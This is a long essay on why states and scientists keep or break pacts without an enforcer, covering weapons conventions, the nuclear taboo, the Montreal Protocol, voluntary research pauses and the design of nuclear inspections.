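Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their first three-way meeting. Their declaration, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. On nuclear weapons, it says that the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. It sets no limits, inspections or date for talks. Apart from a promise by Trump and Xi on artificial intelligence, the meeting led only to an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but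 offers few results* (2026).

The leaders also repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out. The original statement came two years before a treaty that abolished missiles, so repeating it need not be empty. But Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026). The declaration also stresses "state consent" and warns the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. The largest nuclear powers are no more willing to accept a higher authority than they were at the time of the Baruch Plan, eighty years ago.

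The number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth consecutive year, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The world total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads. In *World nuclear forces*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expects that new warheads will soon outnumber those being dismantled. It also finds that governments have become more secretive, partly because treaties that required them to share information have decayed.

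### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official documents. At about the time the convention took effect, the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that used civilian research as a cover for work on biological weapons. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the weapons programme, which produced anthrax and smallpox and tried to make plague resistant to antibiotics.

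In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth, but outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. With the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 used earlier, a government that expected to hide a breach for that long would prefer keeping the pact only if its yearly discount factor were at least 0.96.

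The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, said that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying. If so, the Soviet Union was acting partly out of distrust as well as seeking an advantage, and this was partly an assurance game that failed because neither side could inspect the other. American restraint is also weaker evidence that the pact worked than it seems, because President Richard Nixon ended the US programme before the convention existed, and his advisers thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal.

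The Soviet Union and its successor faced few consequences after they were exposed. Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit suspect sites, but it never opened its main military laboratories to them. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol for the convention, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. They had a point, since a small laboratory can make a dangerous germ with the same equipment it uses for vaccines, but the convention plainly did not work without inspectors either.

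### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the closest thing to a controlled comparison with the biological convention. It too bans a whole category of weapon, but its members must declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons employs several hundred people to oversee this, while the biological convention has a support office of about four.

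Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared agents in July 2023, both long after the original deadline. No other pact on weapons of mass destruction has led to the verified destruction of every declared weapon it covers. Armies had come to see poison gas as cumbersome and not very useful against troops with masks, which probably helped.

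The Chemical Weapons Convention's weak point is its reliance on states to declare their own weapons. In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria had not yet joined the convention, although it had accepted the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use of chemical weapons in war. It joined within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that Syrian government forces had used chlorine in 2014 and 2015, and sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

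Russia, Syria's ally, then used its veto in the Security Council to end the investigators' mandate, just as Baruch had feared. The United States, joined in 2018 by Britain and France, fired missiles at Syrian targets, and in 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights, but neither measure removed the government responsible.

Russia may have kept some of its chemical weapons. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

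States seriously breached both conventions, but inspectors made a difference to what happened next. Without them, the Soviet Union could hide a huge programme for years behind a story about bad meat. Syria's government also denied what it had done, but investigators published evidence against it within months of the attack at Khan Shaykhun. Inspectors also oversaw the removal of most of Syria's stockpile, so its later attacks were probably smaller than they could have been. Such inspections are valuable against a weapon that kills hundreds, but knowing the culprit within months would not be enough for one that could kill millions on its first use.

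### Why has nobody used nuclear weapons since 1945?

No pact among the nuclear powers forbids the use of nuclear weapons, yet nobody has used one in war since August 1945. This may be the most important case of restraint without an enforcer, and scholars disagree about its cause.

Deterrence, the fear of nuclear retaliation, is the standard explanation for nuclear restraint, and it requires neither trust nor conscience. It explains fairly well why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other. But it can't easily explain why nuclear states have accepted stalemate or defeat in wars against opponents that could not retaliate in kind, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan.

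The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral prohibition on using nuclear weapons developed after Hiroshima, and that leaders came to regard them as unlike any other weapons. She compares American decisions about whether to use them in Japan, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Some of her best evidence comes from people who disliked the taboo. The minutes of a White House meeting in March 1953 record President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreeing that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. They would have had little reason to say this if the taboo had not constrained them.

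Critics reply that self-interest could explain the same decisions. Generals in Korea had few suitable targets, and presidents worried about alarming allies, provoking Moscow or setting a precedent. The taboo may also be weaker among the public than Tannenwald's account suggests. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save 20,000 American soldiers, and most approved of the strike even when it would kill two million civilians. The taboo probably binds officials who have to give the order more tightly than it binds survey respondents, but no nuclear state has yet had to choose between the taboo and its own survival.

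Fear of retaliation and moral revulsion do little to prevent a war that starts by mistake. On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Crews prepared for war and fighter aircraft took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. Someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. The incident is well documented in official records and is partly reassuring, because the officers had other sensors and checked them within minutes.

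The second incident was probably more dangerous, though the evidence for it is weaker. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled decades later that the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Orlov said that a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm the captain down. Others who served in the Soviet submarines have disputed parts of this story. If Orlov was right, the outcome depended on who happened to be on board.

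These explanations are compatible. Deterrence best explains the restraint between the superpowers, and the taboo helps explain their restraint towards weaker enemies. Luck explains the cases where leaders might have lost control of events, but it is hard to tell how much luck there has been.

### Reading a record that only survivors can read

The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear war, but that record is compatible with a substantial yearly risk. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the world would have a 44 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for 81 years, and a 63 per cent chance of having one in the next hundred. Even at 3.6 per cent a year, the chance of 81 years without one would be about 5 per cent.

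The 81 years without nuclear war may also be weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The chance of such a record is 92 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, and 19 per cent if it is 2 per cent, so the record seems to favour the lower risk by almost five to one. But if a nuclear war would kill everyone, anyone alive to check the record would find 81 years without one at either level of risk. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call this effect the "anthropic shadow".

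A real nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, which weakens the effect. If it halved the number of people left to read the record, about 33 per cent of readers across many higher-risk worlds would find a clean record, compared with 96 per cent across lower-risk worlds. The evidence would still favour the lower risk, but by about three to one instead of five to one.

Some philosophers reject this kind of discount. John Leslie imagines a man who survives a firing squad after all fifty marksmen shoot. He could not have observed his own death, yet he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that the world is safer than we feared. Philosophers have not settled which reasoning is right, so the clean record alone does not justify much confidence.

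Near misses are more informative because people live to describe them, although this evidence is incomplete, since the worst ones would have left fewer witnesses. Breaches of pacts usually leave witnesses too, so historians can count the states that built a bomb or the attacks in Syria without worrying much about survivorship bias. But they can't count breaches nobody has discovered, and the Soviet biological weapons programme might have stayed hidden for longer if Pasechnik hadn't defected.

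## What has held back other dangerous technologies?

Governments want weapons for their own survival, so weapons are hard to restrain by any pact. People want other dangerous technologies for more ordinary reasons, such as cheap refrigeration, scientific fame or a healthy child. The best-known success in restraining such a technology is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which the world gave up nearly all the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

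### The Montreal Protocol

A thin layer of ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. With less ozone there, people would get more skin cancers and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, could damage this layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam because they are neither poisonous nor flammable. CFCs are so stable that they drift upwards intact until ultraviolet light breaks them apart. Each chlorine atom they release can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

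DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if science showed them to be dangerous. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), a post on a personal blog, suggests that the company didn't expect this to happen. In 1985 a British team reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. DuPont accepted some limits in 1986 but agreed to give up CFCs entirely only in March 1988, after new measurements had linked them to the Antarctic loss. That was slower than in Third Bit's account, which says industry resistance collapsed within two years of the British report. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before the link was proven.

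Substitutes for CFCs made the decision much easier. They cost more, so no company wanted to switch alone, but a rule that also bound its competitors would create a market for the substitutes. DuPont was well placed to supply that market.

The protocol took effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that accounted for two thirds of world consumption, so the first members did not risk acting alone. Rich members promised to halve their use of the main CFCs within about a decade. In 1990 they agreed to stop altogether, and they later brought the deadline forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

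Members also agreed not to trade in the chemicals, or in products containing them, with countries outside the protocol. As FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* explains, this stopped imports from cancelling out members' cuts and gave outsiders a reason to join. The penalty for staying out grew with each new member, because outsiders had fewer countries left to trade with. Only 46 countries ratified at first, but they included all the major producers, according to *An International Climate Success Story* by the Climate Leadership Council, which favours carbon fees on imports.

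Trade bans alone might not have persuaded countries whose people were just starting to buy refrigerators. China and India stayed out of the protocol until its members set up a fund in 1990 to pay poorer countries the extra cost of complying, and both joined within two years. In November 2026, members meeting in Kigali agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the protocol. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the rest is unspent funds.

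When members failed to comply, the others both helped and pressured them. Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not stop production on time. The other members restricted where it could export the chemicals, and donor governments paid to close its factories, which shut by the end of 2000.

Every country has now ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these substances high above Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole. Scientists estimated in 2022 that, under current policies, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic and 2040 over most of the world.

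It is hard to judge this trend from a single year. The 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since 1979, and the Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to unusually strong and persistent winds around Antarctica that kept the air cold.

### How much did the protocol change?

The theory described earlier predicts that a treaty among many countries will achieve little unless they would have done most of what it requires anyway. FAO argues that the Montreal Protocol fits this theory, though it looks like a counterexample. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that joining the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373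 billion, about 65 times the cost. It had banned CFCs in most spray cans in the late 1970s, before there was any treaty.

These figures show that the United States had little reason to cheat. The protocol may still have mattered, because other countries' cuts were worth a further $2,200 billion to the United States alone. Some of those countries would have made cuts without a treaty, but China and India negotiated for payment first, and Russian factories closed only with foreign money. The richest countries would probably have acted anyway, and the protocol probably brought in many of the others.

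### Unexpected emissions of CFC-11

The protocol's best-documented breach involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported ending production by 2010, so the amount in the atmosphere should have fallen at a steady or increasing rate. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Using air samples from remote stations, they estimated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily explain such an increase, so the scientists concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

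Remote stations could trace the gas only to somewhere in eastern Asia. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, visited and telephoned Chinese foam companies, and several said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Stations in South Korea and Japan provided more systematic evidence, recording spikes of the gas when the wind blew from certain directions. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used weather models to trace the spikes back, and found that about 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, or perhaps more, came from eastern China, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

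Chinese authorities inspected foam factories, shut down illegal producers and tightened their controls. By 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back to their earlier level. The breach probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

This was a success for a pact without an outside enforcer, but it depended on favourable conditions. The offenders were companies, so their own government could punish them once embarrassed into it. The gas mixed into air that anyone could sample, and monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Even so, the increase became public only about six years after it began.

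Governments have not fixed the gaps in monitoring. At the Kigali meeting, members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them. They also discussed a persistent difference between the emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, that countries report and those that scientists observe in the atmosphere. In response, they encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

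Some damage comes from uses the protocol permits. It still lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, on the assumption that little escapes. Reimann et al. (2026) put typical leakage at 3.6 per cent of production, compared with 0.5 per cent in their reference case. They estimate that at the higher rate, the ozone layer outside the polar regions could recover about seven years late.

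### Why climate treaties have done less

Legal Planet (2019), responding to a New York Times editorial that held up the ozone treaty as a model, accepts that ozone depletion and climate change both invite free-riding, because cuts impose a net cost on the country that makes them. But the American estimates from 1988 suggest that cutting CFCs did not impose a net cost on the United States. A modest number of companies made CFCs, and most of their customers barely noticed the switch. Cutting greenhouse gases is much more likely to impose a net cost, because fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and replacing them means changing power stations, vehicles, steelworks and farms.

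Countries that leave a climate treaty also lose very little. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent, but nobody could make it accept a target for that period. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving.

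Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined, as one would expect with such light obligations. The United States left in 2020 and returned in 2021. It left again on 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*, and no trade ban followed.

The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, a measure that partly copies the ozone treaty's trade restrictions. But a carbon charge is harder to design than a CFC ban, since almost every product involves some emissions. Cheaper substitutes for fossil fuels may do more to get countries to cut emissions, because they reduce what a country gives up by doing so. The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023.

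### What would a more dangerous technology have in common with CFCs?

The makers of a technology that threatened everyone would have a reason to limit it, as the makers of CFCs did, provided they believed the warnings. At first, only a few producers might have the technology, and members of a pact could then refuse to sell outsiders the equipment or materials they needed. A fund could pay countries for the peaceful benefits they gave up.

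Substitutes are a bigger difficulty. People wanted cold food and firm foam and did not care which gas provided them. A government that wants a weapon for power over rivals will not accept a harmless replacement, because the weapon's danger gives it that power. Where a technology has both peaceful and military uses, a substitute may satisfy only the peaceful users.

The damage to the ozone layer was also slow and reversible. Governments could begin with a 50% cut, find that it was not enough, and tighten the rules three years later. They would have much less room to correct the rules if the first large breach could cause a catastrophe.

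The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 may be a closer model for technologies that only a few states can build. According to FAO, it ended wasteful hunting at sea by Canada and Japan, while Russia and the United States kept the right to hunt seals on land. In return, Russia and the United States gave the other two a share of their pelts, set at 15 per cent each in a later version. Officials could board ships suspected of cheating, and if the parties could not settle a violation, any one of them could end the treaty. That threat was believable because all four would then go back to depleting the herd. The treaty lasted until Japan withdrew in 1941, which suggests that a small self-enforcing agreement can last for decades but depends on relations between its members.

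### Do treaties usually work?

Famous successes are a poor guide to treaties in general. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) examined how treaties perform on average. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries, Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy. About 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine their results statistically. They covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

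The original studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows, child labour and human rights ratings. To compare them, the team converted the results into Z-statistics, which express how far a result lies from no effect. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Some treaties seemed to do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with increases in child labour.

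The team also looked at how treaties hold their members to account. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature associated with better results. Enforcement meant specific penalties, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, that a court, committee or other authority could impose. Arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, concludes that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort, except on trade and finance.

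Members can create and apply such penalties themselves. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, perhaps because a country can raise its own tariffs when another country's tariff increase reduces its sales. This resembles the repeated game described earlier.

The study's team published its plan in advance, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. The plan included the comparisons between subjects and types of enforcement, so the team did not simply pick out those that gave striking results. There are still good reasons to be cautious about the headline finding.

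A Z-statistic usually depends on the precision of an estimate as well as its size. Suppose one treaty raises trade by 2 per cent, with a standard error of half a percentage point, giving a Z-statistic of 4. Another reduces deaths by 50 per cent, but with a standard error of 30 points because there are few wars to study. Its Z-statistic is about 1.7, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Trade economists have huge amounts of data, so they can detect small effects more easily.

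Many studies also compare a treaty's members with non-members, or countries before and after they join. This works badly when a treaty benefits non-members too. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer above all countries, whether or not they have joined, and now there are no non-members left. A treaty that prevented a nuclear war would present the same problem.

Countries choose which treaties to join, too. A government that already intends to comply is more likely to sign, so a treaty can get credit for compliance that would have happened anyway. PoliSciData's *New View on Treaty Effects* outlines a long dispute among political scientists over this, in which later work found that treaties both screen out countries unlikely to comply and constrain those that join. Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments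 may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards, while facing few consequences for breaking them. The finding about enforcement has the same weakness, since governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already mean to keep.

Success is also hard to define. DiMento (2003), in *International Environmental Law*, reviewed earlier assessments of environmental treaties and found that experts used different criteria and had seriously inadequate data. Countries may cooperate fully under a treaty while the sea it covers gets dirtier. American government auditors, whom DiMento cites, found gaps in almost half the reports that countries submitted under the Montreal Protocol, yet the protocol has succeeded by almost any standard.

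Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may have been studied too little to show benefits. The evidence is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the average treaty than to claim that most have failed. The result on oversight is also hard to reconcile with the record on chemical and biological weapons, where inspectors plainly helped. An average over many kinds of oversight, including committees that only read reports, may hide such cases.

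### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists have sometimes held back from risky research without any treaty. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, postponed his plan to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium after colleagues worried that it might spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment, those using genes from animal viruses and those giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique and stood to gain a great deal from it.

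Any good microbiology laboratory could have ignored the request and published first, but none is known to have done so. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments that seemed riskier. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Officials relaxed the rules after experience suggested that most of the work was safe. The guidelines still apply in 2026 to institutions that receive the agency's money for such research.

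By pausing, the scientists lost some months of work but gained more public trust and, probably, lighter regulation. The pause was short, and those who observed it expected to resume. They also knew one another, competed for the same journals and depended on the same funders, so anyone who openly broke the pause would have badly damaged their reputation. None of this restrained people working in secret. The organisers left biological warfare off the agenda, and the Soviet weapons programme went on to develop antibiotic-resistant germs, work that Berg's letter had asked scientists not to do.

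### Editing children's genes

Heritable editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on. At an international summit in 2015, leading scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to use it for reproduction before they had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Most researchers lost little by waiting, since they could still edit embryos in the laboratory or treat patients without affecting their descendants. But thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, the cheap editing tool that made the idea practical, and a fertility clinic could carry out the remaining steps.

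In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safer ways to prevent HIV infection in such children, and the edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy. Several foreign scientists had known about or suspected the project, but none had raised a public alarm. The norm against such editing had no procedure for reporting a breach, and it depended on people who may have assumed that someone else would act.

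The state punished He. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. A 2020 survey of national policies found that about 75 countries prohibited heritable editing and none expressly permitted it. The breach probably strengthened the prohibition, because almost everyone condemned it and governments turned a professional norm into law.

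The prohibition now faces commercial pressure. By late 2025 investors had backed American companies that hoped to make heritable editing safe enough to use, and three professional bodies had called for a ten-year moratorium. No second group is publicly known to have produced a child from an edited embryo. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already avoid doing so by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one, so few people have a strong medical reason to break the rule. Many more people could want editing if it promised taller or cleverer children.

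### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly supply someone trying to build a dangerous virus. In 2009 several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check each order against lists of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. They pay for the staff and software, and may lose impatient customers to competitors that don't screen. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity, which is a good result for a voluntary arrangement. But a malicious buyer needs only one supplier outside the consortium, or a benchtop machine that makes DNA.

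Membership does not guarantee careful screening either. In a test that the FBI knew about, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The researchers could have assembled the fragments with standard techniques.

Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. A US policy issued in 2024 would have required scientists with federal money to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, and they missed his deadline that summer. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, an April 2026 law article, finds that none of the main binding international agreements explicitly mentions synthetic biology, although lawyers generally read them as covering new techniques. In 2026, screening still depends largely on companies'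 willingness to pay for it.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it found enough food outside the laboratory, it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across the world.

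Some of the authors had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had received a grant for work toward this and gave it up. The authors recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, or fund their creation, unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. They thought that building one was at least a decade away and would take large, coordinated efforts, which means few laboratories could defect for now.

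The restraint remains voluntary. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which earlier steps should also stop, which would mean giving up some useful research. Mirror-image molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror-image ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would make such molecules easier to produce, but it would also bring a complete mirror cell closer. Some chemists don't want to give up this work to prevent an organism that nobody can yet make.

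### Binding or weak temptation?

A pact binds people only if they give up something they would otherwise have taken. By that test, the clearest case in this history is the Chinese foam makers, who used the cheaper gas and mostly stopped after scientists caught them and their government acted. China and India also changed course in response to the ozone fund and the trade ban. In the other cases, the people who held back had a better option, expected to wait only a few months, or had no practical use for the technology yet.

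However, weak temptation is sometimes the result of deliberate choices rather than luck. The ozone negotiators weakened the temptation to keep using ozone-depleting chemicals by paying for substitutes and penalising countries outside the treaty. Berg and Adamala acted before companies and careers depended on the work they wanted to stop. Afterwards, it can be hard to tell restraint achieved in these ways from restraint that was always easy.

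But a weak temptation may grow. Keeping the agreement on mirror bacteria requires almost no sacrifice in 2026, but it will be harder if mirror-image medicines become profitable and the companies making them have already paid for most of the steps towards a living mirror cell.

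## Can verification and mutual punishment replace an enforcer?

Once breaking a pact becomes tempting, the parties must be able to detect and punish breaches. If the forbidden technology would give its owner a decisive lead, the other parties have to discover the breach, agree on a response and carry it out before the breaker finishes. Suppose a secret programme takes twelve months and the other governments need five months to agree and act. Inspectors then have to find it within the first seven months, because a later discovery would leave too little time to stop it.

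### How nuclear inspectors measure time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) quantifies this problem using a basic unit called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of that isotope.

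The IAEA also estimates how long a state would take to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb. It cautiously assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested everything else. The table compares these times with the targets for detecting a sudden diversion in the agency's 2001 glossary. The agency may allow itself more time for detection in countries where it has concluded there is no undeclared material.

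| Starting material | Time to make bomb parts | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the worst case, inspectors could learn that metal was missing about three weeks after a state had made it into bomb parts. The estimates leave out transport and assembly, so inspectors would have a little more time than this suggests, and one untested bomb would not let a state dictate to everyone else. But a detection target like this would be far too slow for a technology whose first success was decisive.

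Inspectors can also miss violations. In 2001 the agency planned its material checks to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion where it wanted high confidence, and a 20 per cent chance where it accepted low confidence. Twelve independent checks, each with a 20 per cent chance of detection, would catch slow cheating 93 per cent of the time, but a state that could finish within a month might face only one check.

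False alarms are a problem too, although the agency usually keeps their probability at 5 per cent or less. Suppose one facility in a hundred has diverted material. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each of the others, they would expect about six alarms, five of them false. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate rather than to punish, and investigating takes some of the time available to respond.

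This accounting works only for material that inspectors know about. After discovering undeclared programmes in the early 1990s, the agency adopted a model agreement in 1997 that gives it wider access to look for hidden activities. It still promises "credible" assurance rather than certainty. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

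### Why states refuse inspectors

States could save a lot of money by agreeing not to arm against one another, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), states could remove this fear by letting each other inspect any site, but they refuse because an inspector who confirms that a military base contains no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

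In a mathematical model of such a pact, one state can arm in secret and the other can respond with war or an arms build-up of its own. Inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the pact. No pact is possible if deterring cheating takes more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow.

The amount of inspection a pact needs depends on how quickly a cheat could succeed. Suppose that keeping the pact is worth 1 to a state, getting caught is worth 0 and succeeding in secret is worth 5. If each period of secret work has a 2 per cent chance of success, inspectors need about an 8 per cent chance of catching unfinished work in that period to deter cheating. If the chance of success is 10 per cent, they need a 44 per cent chance.

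The model also implies that a pact would always be possible if inspection gave away no military secrets, however tempting the forbidden weapon was and however slowly the other state could respond. With perfect inspection, that state would learn of a breach at once and could respond as well as if there had been no pact, so it would lose nothing by trying one. But a government that has closed its laboratories and let its scientists find other jobs may no longer be able to respond as well.

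Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. At the time, the United States was helping opponents who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam lived in some of the palaces that inspectors needed to search, and the office that had hidden his weapons programmes also handled his personal security. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

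Iraq's case shows that a government may refuse inspectors even when it has no weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that there would have been no war if Iraq could have safely accepted full inspections. That seems too strong, since removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections. Britain resisted these partly because they would show how weak it was; the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

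The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how careful design can help verify compliance while protecting secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The negotiators settled for more limited access. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

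Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but not how much of that spending better inspection could have prevented. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides have to be open to a deal before the details of enforcing it matter. Stalin and Truman probably were not open to one in 1946. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives more weight to domestic politics, arguing that the uncertainty after a change of leader or during unrest can make arms control possible.

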